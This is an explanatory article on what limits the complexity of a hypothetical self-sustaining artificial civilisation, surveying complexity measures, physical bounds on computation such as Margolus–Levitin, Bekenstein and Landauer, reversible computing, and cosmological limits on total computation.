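# Limits to the complexity a self-sustaining artificial civilisation could reach

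## What a self-sustaining artificial civilisation is, and how its complexity can be measured

A self-sustaining artificial civilisation is a society of artificial minds that runs, repairs and extends its own hardware, energy supply and industry without human help. None is known to exist. The idea appears in astronomy, where researchers look for traces of such societies around other stars, and in forecasts of where artificial intelligence may lead. Both raise the question of how complex such a society could become. Its complexity might be limited by the laws of physics, mathematical limits on computation, slow signals, waste heat, the labour of upkeep, or a failure to keep producing anything new.

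A self-sustaining artificial civilisation might consist of several million software minds running in data centres on a desert plain, with no deliveries from outside. Some minds design processors, and others steer the machines that dig up quartz and copper ore. They operate a solar farm, a chip factory, a foundry and a fleet of repair robots, which also repair each other. When a cooling pump fails, one mind spots the fault, a robot swaps the pump and a workshop makes the next spare. Every new mind starts with access to archives of what earlier minds worked out.

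A self-sustaining artificial civilisation is a society of artificial members that can obtain energy and materials, and repair and replace every one of their own parts, without help. A society can be artificial without being self-sustaining, or the reverse. A remote farming village may come close to sustaining itself but has no artificial members, while a data centre full of cooperating AI programs has only artificial members but shuts down if a transformer burns out and no electrician comes. Engineers use the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that an industrial system makes for itself. Self-sufficiency among AI systems has barely begun. The systems of late 2026 can write software, carry out research projects and work together in large teams, but people still build their chips, power and cool their buildings and replace what breaks, and no AI system can yet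 make its own next processor from ore and sunlight.

To count as a civilisation, a system must also have a division of labour, stored knowledge and an industry. A single mind working alone would not qualify, however large or intelligent, and neither would a billion copies of one program all doing the same calculation.

### Five measures of complexity

Complexity has no agreed definition. *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, a paper on the information in genomes, recounts that the biologist Daniel McShea looked for a trend towards complexity in evolution and concluded, "Something may be increasing. But is it complexity?" The physicist Murray Gell-Mann thought that no single measure could capture everything people mean by the word. Five measures are useful for a civilisation.

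**Description length**, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A row of ten thousand 1s has a very short description length, because the program needs little more than the number 10,000 (about 14 bits) and an instruction to print. Ten thousand coin tosses almost always need a program about ten thousand bits long, because they have no pattern and the program has to list every toss. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

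Random sequences, such as the results of coin tosses, have the greatest description length. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, concluded that description length is really a measure of randomness. For physical systems, it also depends on the level of detail. *Human Civilization I* (2010), a textbook chapter on defining the complexity of human civilisation, starts from description length but warns that a description of a system's microstate, the exact condition of every particle, is not really what people mean by complexity. A litre of room air takes roughly 10^24 bits to describe that way, and more if it is warmer, so a data centre would count as more complex when it overheated. For a civilisation, it makes more sense to use a coarser description that covers its designs, software, archives and the layout of its plant. Even then, a deterministic society sealed off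 from outside data adds almost nothing to its description length, however long it runs.

Bennett's remedy is **logical depth**, the running time that a near-shortest program needs to produce the object. If the shortest program is the best explanation of an object, then its running time counts the steps in the object's most plausible history. Coin tosses are shallow, because their program just prints them. The row of 1s is shallow too, because a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of pi may well be deep: they look random, yet a short program produces them after a lot of work. (Nobody has proved that no short, fast program exists.)

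The "near" in "near-shortest" matters because every string has at least one fast program, the one that contains the string itself. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (Bennett, 2012) uses two numbers to handle this, depth d and significance s. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Those extra bits are unexplained coincidences, and s of them make a quick origin about as believable as a fair coin landing heads s times in a row.

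An object can be old without being deep. An old rock's isotopes show its age, but the rock is shallow because a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution plausibly accounts for it. Under what Bennett calls the slow growth law, a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. No other measure discussed here has a comparable theorem. Depth is hard to use in practice, because proving that an object is deep is possible in principle but takes exponential computation, and there is no way to prove that an object is shallow.

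**Functional information** starts from what a thing does. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it as

I(E) = −log₂ F(E),

where E is a chosen level of performance at a chosen task and F(E) is the fraction of all possible arrangements of the parts that reach it. Their example is a ten-letter message that brings the fire brigade to the right street corner. There are 26^10 ten-letter strings, about 1.4 × 10^14, and they guess that around a thousand would work, FIREONMAIN among them and some misspellings too. That comes to about 37 bits. If only one string worked, the figure would be 47 bits, the maximum for ten letters.

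The number depends entirely on the task, so an enzyme can score high for one reaction and zero for another. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, argue that the same formula covers computer code and scientific knowledge. They also concede that nobody can yet calculate it for most complex evolving systems, because that would require knowing how well every possible arrangement performs. For a self-sustaining civilisation, the obvious task is to keep itself running. This has to be defined more narrowly than lasting, because a boulder also lasts. Wong and colleagues distinguish the static persistence of a boulder from dynamic persistence, which needs a constant flow of energy and is clearly the kind a civilisation has.

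The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposes measuring complexity by **energy use per unit mass**. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he considers information measures too abstract and too hard to apply, and instead uses "energy rate density", the energy that passes through a system per second per kilogram. The Sun's value is only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram because its vast output is spread over a vast mass. The value for a human body is about 2 watts per kilogram, and for a brain it is 10 to 20.

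Anyone with a power meter and a scale can apply this measure, which is an advantage, but its results are sometimes hard to accept. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal, 2008) lists earlier values of Chaisson's in which a microprocessor scores about 100,000 times as high as a brain, and describes the measure as one of dynamic rather than structural complexity. A chip redesigned to do the same work on a tenth of the power would score a tenth as high, which seems backwards for a society that has every reason to save energy. The score also depends on which mass is used. The usual figure for humanity, about 50 watts per kilogram, is the world's 20 terawatts divided by the mass of human bodies, leaving out buildings and machines. A civilisation of software minds has no bodies to weigh, so its score would depend on whether one counted only the processors or the mines and power stations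 as well.

The last measure counts **specialised roles and the links between them**. Ten households that each farm for themselves have one role and hardly any links. If each takes up a different trade and deals with all the others, there are ten roles and 45 links. A thousand roles allow up to 499,500 links, since the maximum rises roughly with the square of the number of roles. Population has little effect on this measure, because a million copies of one mind doing one job fill a single role. The measure's weakness is that a society could double its score by needlessly splitting every job in two. Chaisson shows that counting types can also mislead in biology, where an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human being about 22,300.

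### Noise, a crystal and a city

The measures disagree even about simple cases, such as a disk full of random noise, a crystal and a working city. In the first two rows of the table, each is assumed to have a full description in a file of the same size.

| Measure | Random noise | Crystal | Working city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Highest; the file will not compress | Lowest; one small cell and an order to repeat it | In between |
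| Logical depth | Shallow | Shallow | Deep |
| Functional information, for housing and feeding people | Zero | Zero | High, though nobody can compute it |
| Energy per unit mass | Near zero | Near zero | Tens of watts per kilogram of inhabitants |
| Roles and links | None | One kind of part, one kind of link | Thousands of trades and far more links |

Noise has a longer description than the city but scores lower on every other measure. If everyone left the city overnight and switched off the power, its description length and depth would hardly change, since the streets, pipes and libraries would still be there, but its energy use and number of working roles would fall to zero. Hazen and colleagues similarly point out that a fertilised egg, a living adult and a corpse are all complex, but only the living adult has complex behaviour.

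A limit to complexity is meaningless unless the measure is specified. A civilisation that had stopped growing in mass, power and number of trades might keep increasing in logical depth for a very long time by storing the results of longer and longer computations. Functional information is probably closest to what most people mean when they ask how complex a society could get. It is also the hardest measure to calculate, so in practice researchers use energy, counts of roles, or formal results about description length and depth.

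### Capacity is not complexity

Most of the firm results in physics concern how many bits a system can store and how many operations it can perform. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, call this "capacity". They define it as the number of available states and the maximum rate at which a system can manipulate them, and treat the energy supply and the computer's material as separate factors.

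A blank computer has plenty of capacity but almost no complexity. Bennett rejects computational universality (the ability to run any program) as a criterion of complexity because it does not distinguish a system merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has occurred. He also gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient broth. Adding one bacterium makes the contents much more complex, but when it multiplies into billions they become only slightly more so, because the copies take up a lot of capacity and add little that is new. Artificial minds are at least as easy to copy as bacteria, so the size of their population is a poor guide to the complexity of their society.

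A system's theoretical capacity can also be far higher than its actual activity. Scharf and Witkowski cite an estimate that living things on Earth contain about 5 × 10^37 DNA bases. If cells read all of these at once, the biosphere would perform roughly 10^39 reading operations a second. Even if each operation used close to the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would take 10^20 watts, about a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs. They use the power budgets of single cells to estimate that the true rate is below 10^30 to 10^32 operations a second, at least ten million times lower.

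Memory capacity limits complexity, but the limit differs for each measure. A memory of N bits cannot hold anything with a description length much above N. The functional information of its contents is also at most N bits, which it reaches when exactly one arrangement performs the function. The limit on depth is far higher. A closed machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states, so it must start repeating itself after at most 2^N steps, which is about 10^30 steps for even 100 bits. In practice, because of the slow growth law, the number of operations a society has had the time and energy to carry out limits depth. No such formula exists for roles and links, so we can infer very little from a physical bound on bits about how many trades a society of machines could keep going.

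### Two yardsticks of size

The Kardashev scale, proposed by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964, ranks civilisations by the power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, about 10^17 watts for the Earth. Type II uses the whole output of a star, 4 × 10^26 watts for the Sun, presumably with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light. Type III uses the output of a galaxy, about 10^37 watts for the Milky Way. Humanity uses 2 × 10^13 watts, several thousand times less than a Type I civilisation. The scale is useful because a telescope might detect a civilisation's power use. But it does not measure organisation, since an uninhabited star like the Sun would put out as much power as a Type II civilisation uses.

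A rough unit of computing speed is the brain-equivalent, about 10^16 operations per second. One way to get this figure is to multiply the brain's roughly 10^15 connections between nerve cells by about ten signals a second through each. Both numbers are uncertain, and counting one signal as one operation is only a convention, so the unit could be off by at least a factor of ten either way. By this measure, all eight billion human brains together perform about 10^26 operations a second. Scharf and Witkowski's upper limit for DNA-reading in the biosphere is at least ten thousand times higher, but that doesn't mean bacteria think more than humans do. Operation counts are only useful for comparing similar kinds of computation. A machine that runs at one brain-equivalent has roughly the raw speed of a brain, but whether it can think depends on its software.

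### What can count as evidence

Since nobody has observed an artificial civilisation, every claim about its limits is partly an extrapolation. Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, sorts speculation into three grades. It is scientific if there are strong reasons to expect that future observations or experiments will confirm or refute it, philosophical if it extends scientific knowledge and philosophical principles to answer a fundamental question, and fictional if it goes beyond both. A philosophical claim can later become scientific. In the sixteenth century, no one could say how to check Giordano Bruno's belief in other solar systems, which is now ordinary astronomy. Much writing about the far future of machine societies is philosophical in this sense, but the strength of the evidence behind it varies widely.

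Theorems provide the firmest evidence. A result in mathematics, or one that follows from well-tested physics, holds for any society that meets its assumptions, whatever its members are made of. But theorems mostly concern capacity or a formal measure such as description length. Design calculations, such as those for a computer built around a star, can show that known physics permits something, but not that anyone could build it. A better design could also exceed the limits of the one calculated.

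Engineering and economic studies examine existing mines, factories and spare parts. They are good at revealing dependencies that design calculations omit. They may also overstate the difficulty of self-sufficiency, because present industry grew up around human workers and cheap global trade, and nobody designed it to be small or self-contained.

The only direct observations of artificial populations come from experiments with evolving programs and with groups of AI agents. These populations are far smaller and shorter-lived than a civilisation. They also live in environments that researchers built, so if they stop producing anything new, the cause may be the environment rather than the population. Human history is the only full-scale example of a civilisation that fed, repaired and enlarged itself over thousands of years, but its members were people, who die, forget and cannot copy themselves.

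Astronomical searches could in principle settle whether large artificial civilisations exist. They can mainly detect power use and waste heat; Scharf and Witkowski suggest that nested computing structures around a star might show up as cool sources of far-infrared light. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against large civilisations that use a lot of energy within its range, but very weak evidence against those that are small or use little energy, which could be deep and intricate yet undetectable.

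## Physical limits on the bits and operations of any computer

Physics limits any computer in three ways, whatever the computer is made of. Its energy limits how fast it can run, its energy and size together limit how much it can store, and it has to give off heat whenever it erases information.

### Energy limits speed

Each step of a digital computation puts the machine in a state that a perfect measurement could always distinguish from the previous one. Physicists call such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

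The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, any state is a sum of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting point only when the components have drifted so far out of step that they cancel. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h),

where p_n is the weight of the component with energy E_n. Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards, and find that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part. Orthogonality requires both parts to be zero, which cannot happen before t = h/4E.

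A system that reaches this rate only alternates between two states. For a long run of different states, which is closer to what a computer does, the maximum is half as high, 2E/h. Each extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 steps per second. The theorem assumes an isolated system and measures energy from the lowest level the system can have. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total rate, because each one slows down in proportion.

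Few systems can run at exactly the maximum speed. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that can. Any system that has some chance of being in each of its possible states, such as warm matter, is not among them.

In 1962 Hans Bremermann reached a similar number, arguing from the uncertainty principle that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. Later physicists objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Margolus and Levitin's theorem is a sounder basis for the same idea.

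Their theorem applies to the number of distinct states, however, which may differ from the number of logical operations. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed quantum systems that carry out any number of logic operations while passing through only about three orthogonal states. Such a machine is in a superposition of a huge range of steps in its program. This superposition is a broad wave that moves from the first step to the last, and a wave that broad has very little energy, so energy alone does not limit the number of operations per second.

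Jordan still thinks it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. If there is a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed, an operation on two neighbouring bits takes at least as long as a signal needs to travel between them. For light travelling between atoms 10^-10 metres apart, that is about 3 × 10^-19 seconds. Nobody knows whether Jordan's machines could work despite noise. In ordinary computers each operation leads to an orthogonal state, so the Margolus–Levitin limit applies to them unmodified.

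### Energy and size limit memory

The number of bits a system can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can be in. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that this number, I, obeys

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2),

where E is the system's total energy including its mass, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it, c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on giant computers, restates the bound as 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius.

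Sandberg explains that limited energy and space restrict a system's particles to a limited range of positions and momenta, and that the uncertainty principle prevents this range from being divided into arbitrarily fine steps. Bekenstein reasoned from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. When a box falls into a black hole, the outside world loses the box's entropy and the hole's area grows. If the box could hold much more entropy than the formula allows, the black hole would gain less entropy than the outside world lost, and total entropy would fall.

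This bound is less firmly established than the speed limit. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls it a conjecture and describes many counterexamples, which arise when E includes the energy of the fields inside a region but not that of the walls confining them. Bekenstein generally replied that E must be the energy of the complete system. *The emergence of time* (2019) derives a rigorous version, in which entropy and energy are both measured relative to the vacuum.

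### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies these results to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so 4E/h is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, or about 5 × 10^34 brain-equivalents.

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so Bekenstein's bound would allow it 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's own figure is 2.13 × 10^31 bits, about 75 billion times lower. He obtained it from thermodynamics, by working out the maximum entropy of a litre that contains 9 × 10^16 joules. To a good approximation, the contents would be pure light at 590 million degrees, with entropy

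S = (4/3) k (π²rV/30ħ³c³)^(1/4) E^(3/4),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, V is the volume and r is the number of kinds of particle present (2 for light, which has two polarisations). Dividing S by k ln 2 gives the number of bits. The result hardly depends on which particles exist, since raising r by a factor of 10,000 raises S only by a factor of 10.

The thermodynamic limit is much tighter than Bekenstein's because few low-energy waves fit in a litre. Storing a bit takes the least energy when it uses a photon with a wavelength about as long as the container. If all the energy could go into such photons at a bit or so each, the total would come close to Bekenstein's figure. But only a handful of waves that long fit into a litre, and putting 10^41 identical photons into them creates very few distinguishable arrangements. Most of the energy has to go into short waves, which are more numerous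 but need far more energy per photon. At Lloyd's temperature the litre holds about 4 × 10^30 photons, which store roughly five bits each.

No one could operate such a machine, because all of its matter has turned into radiation. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to radiate away the bits its errors produce. A surface of 0.01 square metres at that temperature can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so at some 10^50 operations per second the machine must make fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even then, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, about the output of the Sun.

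Lloyd's figures for ordinary solid matter are more useful. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and each bit changed 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second, roughly a hundred trillion times the combined speed of all human brains. Sandberg points out that molecules switching faster than 10^15 times a second would start to break their own chemical bonds. The memory estimate is fairly realistic, since experimenters already store bits on single atoms. Sandberg cites a molecular design with about ten atoms per bit, which would put 5 × 10^24 bits in a litre. Reading even 10^23 bits one after another would take thousands of years at 10^12 bits per second.

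Compressing the computer shortens the time signals take to travel between its parts but reduces its memory. In the litre-sized machine, a bit can flip about 10^10 times while a signal crosses the machine, so its parts must work mostly in parallel. The extreme case is a one-kilogram black hole, with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but on only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. This is exactly Bekenstein's limit for that mass and radius. A signal could travel round the hole in about the time one bit takes to flip, so the machine would work as a single serial processor. It would evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds and 10^32 operations.

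Lloyd left open whether anyone could program a black hole. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, are more pessimistic. The hole cannot remove its errors before it evaporates, and it can record at most about 10^16 of them, so its error rate would have to stay below roughly one in 10^16. The answer would then come out scrambled in the hole's radiation, and decoding it may be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

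### Erasing a bit costs heat

Erasing one bit without keeping a copy elsewhere in memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists call this limit Landauer's principle, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who published the argument for it in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without checking which. The cell's two possible states become one, but under the microscopic laws of physics distinct states always stay distinct. The difference must therefore survive somewhere, and if it is not in another part of the memory, it is in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. Their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, and multiplying this by the temperature gives the minimum heat.

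John von Neumann had earlier suggested that every logical operation dissipates about this much energy. Landauer showed that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because its input can always be worked out from its output. An AND gate loses information when it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs give that result. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, 1985) gives an example from arithmetic, where knowing only that a sum is 4 does not reveal whether it was 2 + 2 or 1 + 3.

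The figure of kT ln 2 applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a cell whose two states are physically equivalent, and a reset that always works. Relaxing these conditions can reduce the work needed. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which erasing a bit in an asymmetric cell took less than kT ln 2 of work. Faster erasure takes more work, and only a very slow erasure reaches the minimum.

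Landauer's principle was not tested experimentally for about fifty years. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes a test with a microscopic bead in a liquid. Laser light created two wells where the bead could rest, one representing 0 and the other 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from the bead's movements. As they lengthened the cycle, the average heat fell and levelled off at kT ln 2, the minimum the principle predicts.

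Other groups have found the same in different systems. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports losses within two standard deviations of the limit in tiny magnets, which are much closer to real computer memory than a bead is. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) reports measurements of both the work put in and the heat given off. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016), Neri and López-Suárez got close to the limit with a micromechanical device and related its heat to the chance that a reset fails. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) lists further tests that used single atoms, superconducting circuits and levitated particles, and *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) cites a 2025 test on a quantum system of many interacting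 particles.

These experiments make the principle about as well established as anything in this field, although they erased bits slowly and under laboratory control. By Reilly and Lloyd's estimate, a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation, which is about 35,000 times the minimum the principle allows at room temperature.

If each of the 10^40 operations per second in Lloyd's kilogram of solid matter erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An ordinary computer could therefore never run anywhere near the speed limit.

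### Computing without erasing

A computer that never loses information can avoid Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. Yves Lecerf showed in 1963 that such reversible computing is possible, but almost nobody noticed. Charles Bennett discovered it independently in 1973 and recognised that it could avoid this heat.

Reversible computers use gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. The Fredkin gate, for example, has three input lines and three output lines. It swaps the second and third values if the first is 1, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Such gates are enough to build any circuit, but they also produce "garbage bits" that are not part of the answer. These eventually fill the memory, and erasing them would release all the heat that the gates had saved.

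Bennett's solution is to compute, copy and uncompute. The machine first runs the calculation and keeps the garbage. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, which turns the garbage back into the original input and a clean workspace. In principle, only the answer uses up any memory, and nothing has to be erased.

This takes about twice as long as the original calculation, and the garbage may need one or more bits of memory for every step. Bennett later found a way to use less memory by taking more time. The machine saves a checkpoint halfway through, continues to the end, and then goes back to uncompute the first half. It handles each half in the same way, dividing it into smaller and smaller halves. With ten levels of halving, a calculation of 1,024 stretches needs about 11 checkpoints at a time instead of 1,024, but the machine has to run 3^10,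 or 59,049, stretches, which takes about 58 times as long. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) draws on more than three decades of research into this trade-off.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly. Bennett and Landauer imagine balls moving through pipes filled with a thick fluid, where friction is proportional to speed. Halving the speed halves the energy lost at each step, so the loss can be made as small as one likes by running slowly enough. In living cells, RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes, similarly takes backward as well as forward steps and wastes less energy when chemical conditions make it work more slowly. A civilisation with plenty of material could run ten times as many gates at a tenth of the speed and do the same amount of work for about a tenth of the energy.

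Errors prevent a computer's heat output from falling to zero. In a computer made of colliding billiard balls, the random motion of molecules would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions. Correcting the balls' paths would erase the information about how they had strayed, and so would give off heat. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved a limit for machines that get no fresh memory after the start in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*. If noise flips each bit with probability p at every step, at most (1 − 2p)² of the machine's information remains after each step. With a million bits and a 1 per cent chance of flipping, less than one bit of information remains after about 340 steps. Making enough copies at the start can protect a short calculation, but the number of copies needed triples with every step, so forty steps would take about 10^19 copies of each bit.

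A computer can keep correcting its errors if it has a steady supply of blank bits. It moves the errors into these bits, which it then has to erase. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that t steps with an error rate of ε require about t × ε log₂(1/ε) fresh bits. This number grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however reliable the machine is, but it can be very small. At one error per 10^15 steps, a perfectly efficient machine could perform about 2 × 10^13 steps for each bit it had to erase.

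New records also use up blank memory. Once its memory is full, a society that wants to keep the answer to a calculation or a reading from a telescope must erase old records or find more matter in an orderly state. Reilly and Lloyd therefore measure usable memory by negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. With reversible machines, the resources that computation must use up depend mainly on how many errors a civilisation corrects and how much it records, and only slightly on how many steps it takes. Logical depth could then require quite little energy, because a very long calculation may have a short answer.

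### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a wire, and when the value changes, the energy on the wire turns into heat. This loss has little to do with the Landauer limit. In an adiabatic chip, the most common reversible design, the voltage rises and falls gradually and most of the energy flows back to the power supply. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) puts the possible saving in mains power at a factor of 10 to 1,000.

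This technology is still experimental. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. The main difficulty is the power supply, which has to recover and reuse the energy and usually depends on an inductor, a coil that does not shrink along with the transistors. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for AI hardware, rejected Vaire Computing's approach because its resonators are 34 micrometres across, and cited "immense practical hurdles" for reversible logic in general. The two papers on inductors propose superconducting ones that could sit directly on top of the chip, which would then have to be kept extremely cold.

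Design software is improving too. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a tool that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and calculates whether the energy saved outweighs the extra wires and the uncomputing. According to the paper, losing a bit in these circuits wastes the full switching energy of the wire, far more than Landauer's minimum.

Superconducting circuits have come closest to the limit of kT ln 2. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an eight-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times the limit. Here T is the temperature of the circuit, a few degrees above absolute zero, and the figure excludes the power for the refrigerator.

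### What the limits leave out

These are limits on capacity, so they include useless operations as well as useful ones. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd counts at least one operation whenever two particles interact. By his reckoning, two heavy nuclei that collide in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, but those operations compute only the outcome of that collision. Adding up a column of figures requires a machine whose changes of state follow the rules of arithmetic. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) similarly argues, in relation to speed limits, that a useful computer needs far more structure than a system that merely passes through distinct states. But the paper also gives a theoretical design for a general-purpose computer that reaches its quantum limit, so in theory the extra structure need not slow a machine down.

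The limits also don't depend on whether anyone can build a machine that approaches them. Single operations in some quantum computers already run as fast as the energy of their interactions allows, but nearly all the energy in those computers is in the mass of their atoms and isn't used for computing. Lloyd assumed complete control over every particle in the laptop, and left out the factories, power stations and repair crews that a real one would need. In 2000 he calculated that computers would take another 250 years to match its performance if they kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, but he thought it highly unlikely that they would keep up that pace.

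## How much computation the future universe allows in total

The limits on speed and memory apply to a machine at a given moment. A civilisation that kept its machines running for ever could do an unlimited amount of computing, however slow they were. Whether it could keep them running depends largely on how the universe expands, which determines how much matter it can ever reach and how cold its surroundings become.

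### Dyson's argument for endless thought

In *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that a civilisation could go on thinking forever with a finite store of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and could therefore move into any suitable material. He also assumed a scaling law, which says that if a living creature is copied with every energy in it reduced by some factor, and the copy is put in surroundings colder by the same factor, the copy will be alive and have the same experiences, but more slowly by that factor. The way quantum mechanics links energy and time makes this plausible, though Dyson admitted that nobody could test it.

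A creature's subjective time, u, then builds up in proportion to its temperature T:

u = f ∫ T dt.

Dyson set f at 1/(300 K s), which makes one unit of u about a second of human experience. The power the creature uses is

m = k f Q T²,

where Q is the entropy it produces per unit of subjective time. A human being who gives off 200 watts has a Q of about 10^23 bits, and Dyson's figure for the whole human species was 10^33. He called Q "complexity", but it really measures waste heat, and much of a human body's heat has nothing to do with thinking.

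At half the temperature, the creature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy. If it keeps cooling at the right rate, the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy they use stays finite.

Getting rid of the heat is harder. Dyson calculated that as a body's temperature T drops, the rate at which its electrons can radiate heat falls as T³, while the heat it produces falls only as T². Below about 10^-12 K times Q divided by the number of electrons, a creature that never rested would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, staying awake for only a fraction g of the time but radiating heat all the time. If T and g both fall as t^(−p), where t is clock time, then subjective time grows as ∫ t^(−2p) dt and energy use as ∫ t^(−3p) dt. When p is more than 1/3 and no more than 1/2, subjective time grows without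 limit but total energy use is finite. With p = 0.4, subjective time grows as the fifth root of clock time, so a civilisation would have to wait until the universe was about 32 times as old to double its accumulated experience.

### A lowest temperature

Dyson assumed that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion was speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. If the density of dark energy stays constant, distances between galaxies will grow exponentially. Anything beyond the cosmological horizon, now roughly 15 billion light years away, recedes faster than light and can never be reached.

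A horizon of this kind gives off faint thermal radiation, much as a black hole does. Its temperature is

T = ħH/2πk,

where H is the rate of expansion. This comes to about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. In 1999 Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, used this temperature to argue that Dyson's scheme fails in such a universe. A machine cannot stay colder than its surroundings without spending energy on refrigeration, so the minimum cost of erasing a bit, kT ln 2, stops falling at about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. That is a tiny amount, but a finite store of energy can pay it only a finite number of times. The civilisation could not live off the horizon's radiation either, because cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it would take more energy than the warming supplied.

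The expansion would also leave a civilisation with nothing new to observe. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, it will stretch light arriving from outside the local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, even gamma rays from outside would have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide. From then on, a deterministic civilisation's description length would hardly grow.

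Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could support life with a human metabolism for more than 10^50 years.

### How many bits the future allows

In 2004 the same two physicists turned the argument into a number. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine a shell of self-copying machines that leaves home at almost the speed of light, converts all the matter it meets into radiation and beams the radiation back. The machines can usefully go only halfway to the horizon, because nothing they sent from further out would ever arrive. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches and weakens the returning radiation, on average by another factor of eight in their calculation. That leaves 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon:

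E = Ω_m c⁵/(128GH) ≈ 3.5 × 10^67 joules,

where Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's energy density, about 0.3, and G is the gravitational constant. Dividing E by kT ln 2 at the horizon's temperature gives the number of bits:

N ≤ πΩ_m c⁵/(64ħGH² ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10^120.

If the machines computed where they were and sent back only their results, the total would be about a sixth of this, because each machine would have limited time before it lost contact with home.

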